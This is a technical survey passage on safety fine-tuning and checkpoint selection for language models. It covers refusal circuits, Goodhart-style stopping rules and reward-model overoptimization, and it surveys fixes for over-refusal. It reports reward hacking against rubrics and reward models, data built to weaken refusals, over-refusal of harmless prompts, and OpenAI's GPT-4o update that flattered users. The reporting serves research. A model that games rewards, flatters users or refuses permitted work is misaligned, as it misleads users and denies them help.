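A common way to check for mistakes is to ask a model the same question several times and look for disagreement, but this can fail if training has made the model's answers less varied. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, found that Qwen3-14B gave essentially the same answer all ten times on 28.5% of questions, compared with 1.0% for its base model. On those questions, the check can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The rate was 0.5% for Tülu 3, another open model, so the problem depends heavily on the training recipe.

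Most of this evidence comes from general post-training, of which safety training is only a part. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) studied safety training more directly, comparing three strengths of SFT before reinforcement learning for safety. Fairly light SFT kept the answers more varied and led to the best balance between safety and refusals after reinforcement learning. The strongest SFT overfitted but still did slightly better than the weakest. The SFT checkpoint that scores best by itself may therefore not be the best starting point for reinforcement learning.

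### Drift in refusal circuits

Yu and colleagues looked for signs of damage inside the model by searching for a refusal circuit, a small set of neurons that can produce refusals without the others. The search leaves the weights unchanged and chooses which neurons to keep, so that the kept neurons refuse harmful requests and the rest comply. In Llama 3 8B, before any safety training, a circuit with a density of 0.74% refused every harmful test prompt, while the rest of the model refused none.

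They then gave this model safety SFT and searched for the circuit again at successive checkpoints, starting each search from the previous circuit. They measured overlap as the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in either. For example, two circuits of 100 neurons that share 88 have an overlap of 88/112, or 0.79. The overlap between circuits at neighbouring checkpoints fell from 0.98 at the start to 0.78 after 20 checkpoints. The overlap with the circuit from before safety training fell to about 0.60.

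These numbers are hard to use in a stopping rule. When Yu and colleagues ran separate searches on the same checkpoint, the circuits they found had an overlap of only 0.26, so a model has many possible refusal circuits. Part of the apparent drift may come from the search moving among them. Continuing the search on an unchanged checkpoint would show how much of the drift comes from this.

The link between drift and lost ability is also a hypothesis. Yu and colleagues suggest that changes to refusal circuits affect weights the model needs for other tasks. To test this, they restricted safety training to the original circuit. Llama then scored 48.9% on GSM8K after SFT, compared with 45.8% for ordinary LoRA. But it scored 49.1% when training was restricted to the same number of randomly chosen neurons, so changing fewer weights may explain the preserved ability. Choosing the circuit's neurons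 mainly helped safety, as attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time instead of 20.3%, averaged over four seeds. For now, drift is at most a reason to run more behavioural tests.

### Safety lost in later training

A well-chosen checkpoint can lose its safety in the next stage of training. The reasoning training that produced s1.1-32B raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4% before Huang and colleagues did any safety training.

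Even harmless data can have this effect. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned three safety-trained models on different kinds of data. A judge scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help).

| Model | After ordinary harmless data | After harmless data designed to weaken refusals | After harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
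| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

Ordinary harmless data did little damage, but the specially designed data did much more, even though a content filter flagged none of it. Training on it made the models answer where they had been inclined to refuse, and the change spread to harmful requests. Training meant to reduce over-refusal also makes models answer more often, so developers should measure H again afterwards, even if every new example is harmless.

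A test on ordinary requests would not have revealed the damage. The 8-billion-parameter Llama refused 6 of 200 ordinary prompts before this training and 7 afterwards.

*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) may explain why harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. It found that some attention heads (components that pass information between words) carry signals for both refusal and hallucination. Training that suppresses hallucination in those heads may suppress refusal too.

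The order of training stages can also matter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) taught models to refuse harmful requests and to decline questions whose answers they didn't know. Teaching safety first substantially reduced general ability, while teaching it second preserved ability and still produced both kinds of refusal. Testing each stage separately on the starting model would not have revealed this.

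Developers therefore need to repeat the full set of tests after every stage, including H, the benign refusal rate (B) and the tests for side effects. Tests can give conflicting results about whether a model has become safer. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tracked a small Llama model over five epochs of ordinary instruction training. One judge rated the model's answers as less harmful over that period, while another found that the model complied with more requests. If the new stage fails to meet a limit, the developer can compare its intermediate checkpoints with the model from before the stage. This requires keeping the earlier model until the final one has passed.

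## Deciding to stop when true quality cannot be measured

People can rarely judge every checkpoint, and developers may have to decide whether to stop a run before anyone has judged any. They therefore look for signals they can calculate during training. One stopping rule has a proven guarantee, but its conditions are hard to meet for a language model. Substitutes that are easier to use have no such guarantee.

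### A rule with a proof

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) proved in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that a developer can stop training before the true reward falls, without measuring that reward. The developer only needs to know an upper limit on how far the proxy reward differs from the true one.

The proof treats training as movement through a geometric shape. Karwowski and colleagues describe each policy, or rule for choosing actions, by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later actions. These frequencies work as coordinates, so every policy is a point. The points form a shape with flat faces that is convex, meaning a straight line between any two of its points stays inside.

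A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further its point lies in that direction. The angle between the proxy reward and the true reward measures how much they disagree. At 0° they rank all policies identically, and at 90° moving straight along one leaves the other unchanged.

Training moves the point in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest. Inside the shape, that is the proxy's own direction, and the true reward rises too if the angle between the two rewards is below 90°. Eventually the point reaches a face and can't go any further in that direction, because no policy can take an action less than 0% of the time. It then slides along the face in the direction that still raises the proxy most. Moving this way may lower the true reward while the proxy keeps rising. Each new face changes the direction again, so the true reward could start to fall at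 any of them.

Let θ be the largest angle that the developer thinks possible. The rule is to stop at the first checkpoint where, for the next step,

proxy gain ÷ distance moved < sin θ × size of the proxy.

The size of the proxy is the most it can gain per unit of distance. Suppose this size is 1, and three successive steps gain 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 per unit of distance. If θ is 30°, sin θ is 0.5, so the developer stops after the second step because the third gains less than 0.5. If θ is 10°, sin θ is 0.17 and training continues.

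The gain also gives the angle between each step and the proxy's direction. A gain of 0.4 means an angle of about 66°. If the true reward's direction were 30° from the proxy's, on the side away from the step, it would be 96° from the step, and the true reward would fall by 0.11 per unit of distance. If it were at most 10° from the proxy's, it would be at most 76° from the step, and the true reward would still rise.

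The preprint's pseudocode reverses this inequality, so code for the rule should use the formula in Corollary 1, which is the one given here. The corollary also shows that the rule picks the checkpoint with the best worst-case true reward, provided that the gain per unit of distance never increases during the run. If it does increase, the rule still prevents a fall in true reward but may stop at a worse checkpoint than necessary. The guarantee no longer holds if the real angle is larger than θ.

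### What the guarantee costs

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial problems, such as crossing a grid, where they could calculate the true reward exactly. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 training curves. With it, the true reward never fell, although numerical errors left 320 cases without a result.

Following the rule also sacrificed a good deal of true reward. The table shows the losses for one of the two training methods, and those for the other were similar.

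| Problem | Average loss of true reward | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff to avoid | 44.5% | 44.4% |
| Grid with a safe path | 41.2% | 36.1% |
| Plain grid | 28.8% | 21.1% |
| Tree of choices | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Random connections between situations | 10.4% | 0.1% |

The losses are large because the rule stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall. In about four-fifths of the curves, the actual true reward never fell, so stopping early could only lose reward. Losses tended to be smaller when the angle was small.

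The first difficulty with a language model is the number of possible situations and actions. Every partial answer is a separate situation, and every word fragment that could come next is an action. With 50,000 possible fragments, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 fragments. Developers can estimate the frequencies by sampling answers, but the estimates would take a lot of compute and be noisy.

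The angle is even harder to estimate. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using the amount of data behind the reward model, or expert judgements of the true reward. But the developer is short of expert judgements, and judgements of ordinary answers would show only how good the proxy is there. The angle also has to account for the unusual answers that training moves towards, where reward models are most likely to fail. Choosing a very cautious angle doesn't help much, because at 80° the rule stops as soon as the gain drops below 98% of its maximum.

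The rule may be more useful for deciding when to gather evidence. Karwowski and colleagues suggest collecting more information about the true reward when the stopping condition is met, using it to improve the proxy, and then continuing training.

### A fixed KL budget

A much simpler rule is to end the run when KL divergence from the starting model reaches a set limit, such as 20. This needs no judge, and it restricts how far a faulty reward model can push the language model. But the gold-reward curves described earlier peak at different KL divergences for different reward models, so a limit that suits one run may be wrong for another.

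The available evidence is on KL penalties rather than fixed budgets, and it suggests the right setting varies widely. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against a small proxy reward model and measured its quality with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. With a single proxy, they needed a penalty of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, which considerably limited the gold reward. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran similar simulations with a larger proxy and found that penalties above 0.001 lowered the final gold reward.

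Two models at the same KL divergence can also differ in quality. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that longer training could find a model with a higher reward than a partly trained model at the same KL divergence.

The measured KL divergence also depends on how the developer estimates it. The usual estimate averages the log-ratio of new to old probabilities. Coste and colleagues instead averaged half its square, which is less noisy and never negative. The two estimates are close after small changes to the model but not after large ones. If training raises the probability of a refusal from 1% to 99%, the usual formula gives 4.5 and the other gives 10.6. A developer who borrows a KL budget from another team therefore needs to know which formula that team used. A better starting point is a budget from the developer's own earlier run, if that run used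 the same reward model and people judged its checkpoints.

### Disagreement among reward models

Several reward models trained on the same preferences will usually give similar scores to answers that are similar to those in their training data. If their scores start to diverge, the language model may be producing answers whose quality can't be determined from the preference data.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their seeds. They then tried training on the models' average score, on their lowest score, and on the average minus a multiple of the variance. If the five models score an answer 5, 1, 1, 1 and 2, the average is 2 and the variance is 2.4, so subtracting half the variance leaves 0.8. An answer that all five score at 2 has no variance, so its score stays at 2.

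Coste and colleagues scored each response with several reward models, then used either the lowest score or the mean minus the variance as the reward. Both methods reduced overoptimization during reinforcement learning, as measured by the gold reward model. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no noticeable loss of performance. This is good evidence for using several reward models in training, but they did not test whether disagreement among the models is a good reason to stop training.

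Their measurements do show that the variance between the reward models' scores can rise during training. When they trained on the average score, the variance almost tripled. With a quarter of the preference labels deliberately wrong, it started much higher and grew about 2.5 times, so a developer should watch the change from the start of each run rather than use one threshold for every run. When they subtracted the variance from the average score during training, it grew by only about 20%, because the language model had learned to avoid answers that the reward models scored differently. This also makes the variance less useful as a separate warning.

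Eisenstein and colleagues found the same trend with rankings. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five separately pretrained models, using five fine-tuning seeds for each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. As RLHF on a summarization task progressed, the reward models agreed less about how to rank new answers, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than those that shared it, so varying only the fine-tuning seed gives a weaker warning. Rankings are safer to compare than raw scores, which mean different things in different reward models.

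The worst failures occur when all the reward models share the same error. In the assistant experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, about 8% of the answers in the preference data contained lists. After training, about 50% of answers did, both with three of the five individual reward models and with all five combined. In summarisation, training for quality doubled the length of the summaries, while training for factual accuracy produced shorter ones that left out numbers. Disagreement between the reward models would give little warning of such changes because all of the models reward them.

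Developers can catch some of these cases by tracking the length of answers, the share with lists and the amount of copied text, and comparing these values with those in the preference data. A value far outside the range in that data is a reason to read the answers, even if all the reward models give them high scores.

### Outliers inside the reward model

Other signals come from the reward model's internal activity. Miao and colleagues designed a reward model called InfoRM, which compresses each answer into a short list of numbers (128 in their best version). It is trained to keep information that predicts human preferences and discard the rest. They then compared where the SFT model's and the RLHF model's answers fell in this compressed space.

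One index measures how far the RLHF model's answers are from the SFT answers. The RLHF answers are grouped into clusters, and the number of answers in each cluster is multiplied by the distance from the cluster's centre to the nearest SFT answer. The index is the sum of these products. For example, if one cluster has 90 answers and a distance of 0.1, and another has 10 answers and a distance of 5, the index is 9 + 50 = 59. In one run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high.

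They checked the signal against GPT-4, which they asked to flag answers that were overly cautious, missed the user's intent, or contained repetitive or meaningless text. Across 16 datasets, the flagged answers tended to be outliers. The signal is relevant to refusal training because excessive caution was one of the faults checked, but the check doesn't show whether the signal would catch faults that GPT-4 wasn't asked to look for.

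Miao and colleagues also propose a stopping rule, but they don't report testing it. The rule ends the run when the latest change in the index is more than ten times the average of all earlier changes. This could detect a sudden jump but would miss a steady rise. If the index rises by 10 at every test, the latest change always equals the average, so the run continues however high the index climbs. The rule also ignores the direction of the change, so a sudden fall in the index, which is an improvement, could end the run.

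*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) replaces the index with the share of answers that are outliers. It measures each answer's distance from the centre of the SFT answers, allowing for how much those answers vary in each direction. An answer counts as an outlier if, under a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of SFT answers would lie that far out. The starting model should therefore score about 1%. In runs that trained four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with an ordinary reward model, the share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. GPT-4's preference for the trained models also declined late in those runs.

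Both papers found that the signal does not carry over to the internal activity of an ordinary reward model, where outliers are often good answers. A developer can still train with an ordinary reward model and use InfoRM only as a monitor. InfoRM remains an independent check only if it stays out of the training objective. The 2025 paper also describes a penalty on distance in the same space, and a run trained with that penalty will have few outliers partly because it learned to avoid them.

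An outlier can be a good answer. For example, a good refusal may be an outlier if the SFT model rarely refuses dangerous requests. Before using the signal for safety training, the developer should read a sample of outliers from a run that people have already judged.

### Signals from the language model itself

The language model's own probabilities can also provide a signal. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied training in which a judge model checks each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. At each checkpoint, they showed the language model the rubric and had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated

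gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it.

The averages are per word fragment. If the average is −1.3 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.5. The gap shrinks towards zero as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. When the gap stops shrinking, the model has probably stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the gap with scores from a panel of three stronger judge models in four runs on medical and scientific questions. Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With a weak training judge, the panel's score peaked partway through training, while the training reward was highest at or near the last checkpoint. On a separate medical test, one of these runs peaked at step 200 and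 had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

With a stronger training judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, so it gave no reason to stop. On the medical questions, the panel preferred the final model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, with little penalty for errors or padding. The gap can show that a model has stopped learning the rubric, but not what the rubric leaves out. These results come from only one seed per configuration.

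Changes in the weights are another possible signal. A developer could fine-tune one copy of the model to show a fault, such as flattery, and another to avoid it, then subtract one set of weight changes from the other. The developer could then compare the resulting direction with the weight changes at each checkpoint. This method would cover only faults chosen in advance, and it might miss the same fault if it arose through different weight changes. The developer would need to test the method on runs with known outcomes before using it to decide when to stop a new one.

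### Waiting for the reward to level off

The cheapest signal is the training reward, which the run already records. Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta (2026), in *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training*, propose stopping when

(reward now − reward k steps ago) ÷ (reward now − reward at the start) ≤ δ.

If the reward began at 0.20, was 0.68 a hundred steps ago and is now 0.70, the last hundred steps produced 0.02 of the total gain of 0.50, or 4%. This is below a δ of 5%, so the run stops.

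Researchers studied four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems. About 70% to 80% of the improvement came before the reward began to level off, roughly a fifth of the way through training, so stopping there would give up the other 20% to 30%. They recommend stopping after about 70% to 80% of one epoch, when little improvement remains.

The formula can also end a run that is still improving steadily. If the reward rises by the same amount at every step, the latest k steps account for a shrinking share of the total gain. With δ at 5%, the rule stops the run after about 20 × k steps. A larger k delays this, and the developer can also require the recent gain to be small in absolute terms before stopping.

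Ghosh and colleagues checked the rule only against the training reward, so their results show how to save computing time rather than how to avoid harm. In mathematics, a correct answer usually earns the reward, so reward and true quality may be closely linked. With a flawed reward model, true quality may peak while the reward is still climbing, as it did with the weak judges in the rubric experiments. Training loss is not a dependable substitute either. In the *EvalStop* simulations, held-out tests were a better guide than training loss or the reward model's score.

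### Using the signals to decide when people should look

These signals are better suited to deciding when to ask for human judgement than to replacing it. If the developer saves checkpoints throughout the run, they can pause when a signal changes sharply and have people compare answers from the current checkpoint with answers from one saved before the change. A false alarm then wastes only the time spent reading those answers.

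A developer can compare an earlier checkpoint with a later one without judging every checkpoint. With 200 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 3.5 percentage points. If the later checkpoint wins only 40% of them, it is very probably worse. A result of 48% would be inconclusive, and the developer could collect more comparisons or keep the earlier checkpoint.

Scheduling a few comparisons at fixed points in the run is also worthwhile, even if no signal changes. In the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, all the reward models rewarded the growing use of lists, and the gap still closed despite the failings of the medical answers. In both cases, someone had to read the answers to find the problem.

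## What to change when no checkpoint is good enough

A stopping rule can only choose among the models a run produces. If none is acceptable, the developer has to change the run or do something with its saved models other than pick one. The remedies below go roughly from least to most resource-intensive.

### How to tell that the run is at fault

If no checkpoint meets every limit, the developer should check that the run was long enough and the checkpoints close enough together before changing the training. If B is well within its limit at the last checkpoint and H is still rising towards its floor, more steps may solve the problem. If one checkpoint fails on H and the next fails on B, there may be an acceptable checkpoint between them. But if B exceeds its limit while H is still far below its floor, and the same thing happens with a new seed, choosing a different step will not help.

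The run can also be the problem when a few checkpoints seem to pass. Suppose H must be at least 90% and B at most 10%, and the developer tests each on 500 prompts. With the margins described earlier, a checkpoint needs a measured H of at least 92.2% and a measured B of at most 7.8%. If H reaches 92.2% only after B has passed 9%, the checkpoints that meet the original 90% and 10% limits may have done so by luck. Testing on 5,000 prompts of each kind shrinks the margins to 0.7 points, which may show that some checkpoints do meet both limits. If the window of passing checkpoints is still too narrow, or vanishes with another seed, the developer needs a different run.

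### Mixing saved models

Mixing the weights of two saved models needs no training:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ) × θ_before + λ × θ_after.

Here λ is the safety-trained model's share of the mixture. The mixtures lie on a straight line between the two models' weights, which the training run probably didn't follow, so they may offer trade-offs that no checkpoint had. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that averaging models gave a much better balance between alignment and forgetting than a larger KL penalty did.

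*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* mixed base models with their fully post-trained versions, using a curved path that gave nearly the same results as the formula. These are the figures for Gemma 3 12B:

| Share of the trained model | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Calibration error | Following instructions (IFEval) | Safety score (ToxiGen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
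| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.22 | 40.7% | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

Going a tenth of the way back to the base model improved knowledge and calibration and barely affected instruction following, but it lost about two-thirds of the safety gain. For Qwen2.5 7B, all nine mixtures scored slightly below the base model on safety (57.8 to 59.3, compared with 60.3), although the paper argues that no mixture is less safe than the base model, which is already public. In any case, a developer who needs a safe model has to compare the mixture with the safety-trained model. Mixing in the model from just before the safety run, instead of the base model, may preserve more of the safety gain, but this experiment didn't test that.

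The developer can choose λ by setting a limit in advance on how much general ability the model may lose. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) used the largest share of an adversarially trained model that kept the mixture's accuracy on a common-sense test within 5 points of the original model's. That share ranged from 10% to 50% across six models, so such a limit can leave little of the safety training in the mixture.

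Averaging several checkpoints from one run is a milder option. *Rewarded soups* (2023) attributes part of the benefit of averaging to lower variance. In *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging* (2025), the best average from a preference-training run scored about 1% higher than the final checkpoint on combined tests of toxicity and truthfulness. It was the best of several compared on those same tests, so some of the gain may be luck. A gain of that size also won't make a badly failing run acceptable.

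Finding good mixing weights for many models takes many tests. *SLIM* (Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo, 2026) reduced the number by testing each model alone and each pair mixed equally, then fitting a quadratic curve to predict the scores of other mixtures. For eight models, this took 36 evaluations and four to five GPU-hours. The predictions ranked new mixtures well by average score, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.96, but the correlation for one model's mathematics score was −0.24.

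Safety may be just as hard to predict. A quadratic through the Gemma safety scores at shares of 0, 0.5 and 1 predicts a score of about 74 at a share of 0.9, but the measured score was 58.2. The developer should therefore measure safety on the mixture itself and, as with any checkpoint, confirm the choice on new prompts.

### A lower learning rate

Lowering the learning rate requires one new run. It makes each step smaller, which helps if the original run jumped over the acceptable window, as Fanar's did in the Arabic experiments. At a tenth of the learning rate, the jump that took Fanar five steps would take roughly 50, so testing every five steps would cover about ten checkpoints along the way.

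However, training with a lower learning rate mostly follows the same path. If H and B rise together because training affects harmful and harmless prompts in similar ways, a lower rate will produce much the same pairs of values. It may have another benefit, since *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* cites evidence that models fine-tuned at low learning rates memorize less and generalize better. But if the rate is too low, the model may hardly change before the run ends.

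### Harmless examples that match the harmful ones

Ordinary requests in the training data may not prevent over-refusal if they look nothing like the harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that models learn to refuse requests over harmless wording that also appears in harmful training prompts. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains the harmless phrases "create a video" and "can you help me". The paper calls such wording a refusal trigger.

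To find the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and keep everything else. For example, a prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. After refusal training, a Llama 3 model refused 71% of these rewrites, but only 45% of versions that had less in common with the originals.

They then paired the rewrites with helpful answers and used the pairs in place of Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The table shows the results of SFT on a version of Llama 3 8B that had rarely refused anything.

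| Test | Before | With about 22,000 Alpaca examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School mathematics problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmless look-alikes refused (OR-Bench-Hard-1K) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful prompts answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The Alpaca result is surprisingly bad. Bianchi and colleagues trained on a similar amount of ordinary data and saw nothing like it, so Xue and colleagues may have used poor settings for their Alpaca run. A better test of the idea keeps the method but makes the rewrites less like the harmful prompts. This change raised refusals on Koala from 21.1% to between 54.6% and 60.3%, and cut the share of harmful prompts answered from 8.0% to about 4%.

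Matched examples therefore reduce over-refusal but also make models less safe. Safety fell more with reinforcement learning, where the model answered 25.3% of SORRY-Bench prompts, compared with 8.2% when trained with Alpaca. Every model trained on matched examples still refused more than half of OR-Bench-Hard-1K. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by keywords, which can miscount them. They also compared only finished models, so a developer who uses this method still has to find the best checkpoint.

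### Retraining a single layer

If over-refusal is the only problem, the developer can correct the finished model instead of repeating its safety training. ACTOR, which Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Just Enough Shifts*, does this by training one layer. It first averages the layer's activity on harmful prompts and subtracts the average on harmless ones. The difference is a direction, R, associated with refusing. Each prompt then gets its own training target:

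target = a − α × (the part of a that lies along R),

where a is the layer's activity on that prompt. For harmful prompts, the minus becomes a plus. If α were 0.1, a harmless prompt with a component of 10 along R would move back by 1, and one with a component of 2 would move back by 0.2. Prompts that the model is already close to answering therefore change little.

Training Llama 2 7B this way took four minutes on one GPU. The share of harmless look-alikes it answered, averaged over five test sets, rose from 61.5% to 90.7%, while its refusal rate on AdvBench's harmful requests fell from 99.6% to 99.0%. After SFT, the model was equally safe on AdvBench but answered only 81.3% of the look-alikes. Most of the training look-alikes came from the same collections as the tests, but that doesn't explain the gain, because the average was still 89.7% with just 25 look-alikes, all from XSTest.

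The method helped Gemma 7B much less. Its answer rate rose only from 71.8% to 77.0%, and it became slightly less safe. Moving every prompt by the same amount made the model write nonsense, and too large an α quickly destroyed its safety. The best α was 0.0004 for one model and 0.003 for another, so the developer has to search for it and then check it on new prompts. AdvBench's requests are plainly worded, so the experiment doesn't show whether the retrained models became easier to jailbreak.

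*ACTR* (2026) suggests that which neurons are trained can determine whether a run causes over-refusal. Training selected neurons in Qwen3-8B raised the refusal rate on XSTest's harmful prompts from 77.0% to 89.5%, and on its harmless prompts from 4.4% to 6.4%. Training random neurons raised the rate to 86.0% on harmful prompts and 52.0% on harmless ones.

### Holding each reward at a limit

RLHF often combines several rewards, which can stop being useful at different points in a run, much as harmlessness and helpfulness did for Bai and colleagues.

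Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, first estimate the value of each reward beyond which true quality falls. Training then holds each reward at that value while keeping the model as close as possible to its starting point. It does this by adjusting each reward's weight as it goes:

weight ← weight + step size × (target − current reward).

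If harmlessness has a target of 0.6 and has reached 0.7, its weight falls. Should the weight become negative, training pushes harmlessness back down.

They tested this by training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write the next line of a conversation. One reward measured how similar the line was to a human reply, and another measured whether the intent matched. They used an average of other text measures as a proxy for true quality. The constrained method beat ordinary reinforcement learning and remained more stable when they trained for three times as long. Targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results, as did targets estimated for each reward separately.

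With this method, developers have to choose targets instead of a stopping point. Finding the targets took ten runs, although a variant searched for them during a single longer run. Both approaches need measurements of true quality. The theory also covers only the average over training, not the final model that a developer would release. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this limitation.

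Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tried the constrained method on newer models and found a more basic fault. The gold reward kept changing even while the proxy reward stayed near its limit, because two sets of answers can earn the same proxy score and differ in quality.

### Keeping answers where the reward model is reliable

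Dai and colleagues instead limit which answers the language model learns to write. They also train their reward model to predict the next word of the answers in its own training data. When the language model writes a word that this prediction rules out, training gives that word the lowest possible value. Words that the data supports keep their normal value, so the language model can move far from its starting point as long as it keeps to those words.

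The reward model was less accurate when answers contained unsupported words, which supports this approach. It matched the gold model on 58.1% of those comparisons, versus 75.9% of comparisons between supported answers. In runs with a 7-billion-parameter language model and three sizes of reward model, gold reward kept rising with this method but peaked and then declined with most of the alternatives.

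The method can't correct errors in the preference data. If people preferred answers with invented web links, those links count as supported. The method could also discourage good refusals if the data contains few thoughtful ones. Since a language model never gives any word zero probability, the developer has to choose a cut-off for "unsupported". The experiments also relied on a gold model, whose judgements are more consistent than people's.

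### Changing what counts as a good answer

Sometimes no checkpoint is good enough because training allows only two kinds of answer and both are bad. OpenAI's o3 model had learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how o3 handled two requests for the same details about igniting a firework material from a distance. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded suspicious.

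For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to "safe completions", which judge the answer instead of the request. During SFT, the model learns to answer fully, to give only general guidance that is safe, or to decline and suggest alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. Dangerous instructions earn nothing because s is 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, and a safe overview with h = 0.6 earns 0.6. OpenAI also rewrote its rules on illicit behaviour, so that an answer now breaks them if it would make harm materially easier.

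OpenAI trained two otherwise matching models, one with refusals and one with safe completions. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, the safe-completion model was safer where the user's intent was unclear and about as safe elsewhere. On malicious prompts, its safe answers were more helpful by more than one point on a four-point scale. People who compared the two models on 2,000 prompts rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the other model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%.

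GPT-5 showed a larger improvement over o3, but the two models differ in many other ways. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. On biology prompts, 14.7% of them had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

In the matched pair, safe completions did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illicit acts. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor. The reward may encourage some of them, since an answer with h = 1 and s = 0.8 gets a higher reward than a perfectly safe one with h = 0.7. Training can also overoptimize both scores, since they come from reward models.

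Safe completions also change what a refusal rate means. Suppose a refusal-trained model refuses 92 of 100 harmful prompts and gives harmful answers to the other eight, while a model trained on safe completions refuses 60, gives safe general guidance on 35 and gives harmful answers to five. The second model is safer, but its H is 60%, so a 90% floor would reject it. B can make a model look better than it is, because a vague partial answer to a harmless question counts as a success.

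The developer therefore needs to replace the floor on H with a limit on unsafe answers, preferably weighted by severity, and to score helpfulness on harmless prompts as well as counting refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) instead makes refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which prompts the model refuses, so H keeps its meaning.

### Matching the remedy to the symptom

| Symptom | Remedy to try first | Is a stopping rule still necessary? |
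|---|---|---|
| The trained model is safe but has lost other abilities | Mix it with an earlier model | Not for the mixing, but λ needs the same limits and a final test |
| H and B jump between neighbouring checkpoints | Lower the learning rate | Yes |
| The model refuses harmless prompts worded like the harmful training prompts | Add matched harmless examples | Yes |
| A finished model is acceptable except for over-refusal | Retrain one layer | Yes, along with a limit on α |
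| One reward has gone too far while another is still too low | Hold each reward at a limit | Yes, because quality can change while the rewards stay still |
| Quality falls as answers become unlike the preference data | Restrict training to supported answers | Yes, because the preference data may be wrong |
| The model either refuses or gives away too much | Train for safe completions | Yes, based on unsafe answers and helpfulness instead of H and B alone |

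## How developers choose and justify a final checkpoint

Developers usually publish test results for the model they release, but rarely for the checkpoints they reject. One of the most detailed accounts of a large company's release decision covers OpenAI's mistaken release of a sycophantic GPT-4o update, which it withdrew in April 2025.

### How OpenAI came to release a sycophantic GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that staff often test many small training changes separately, then combine them into one model and test the result. The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

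Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

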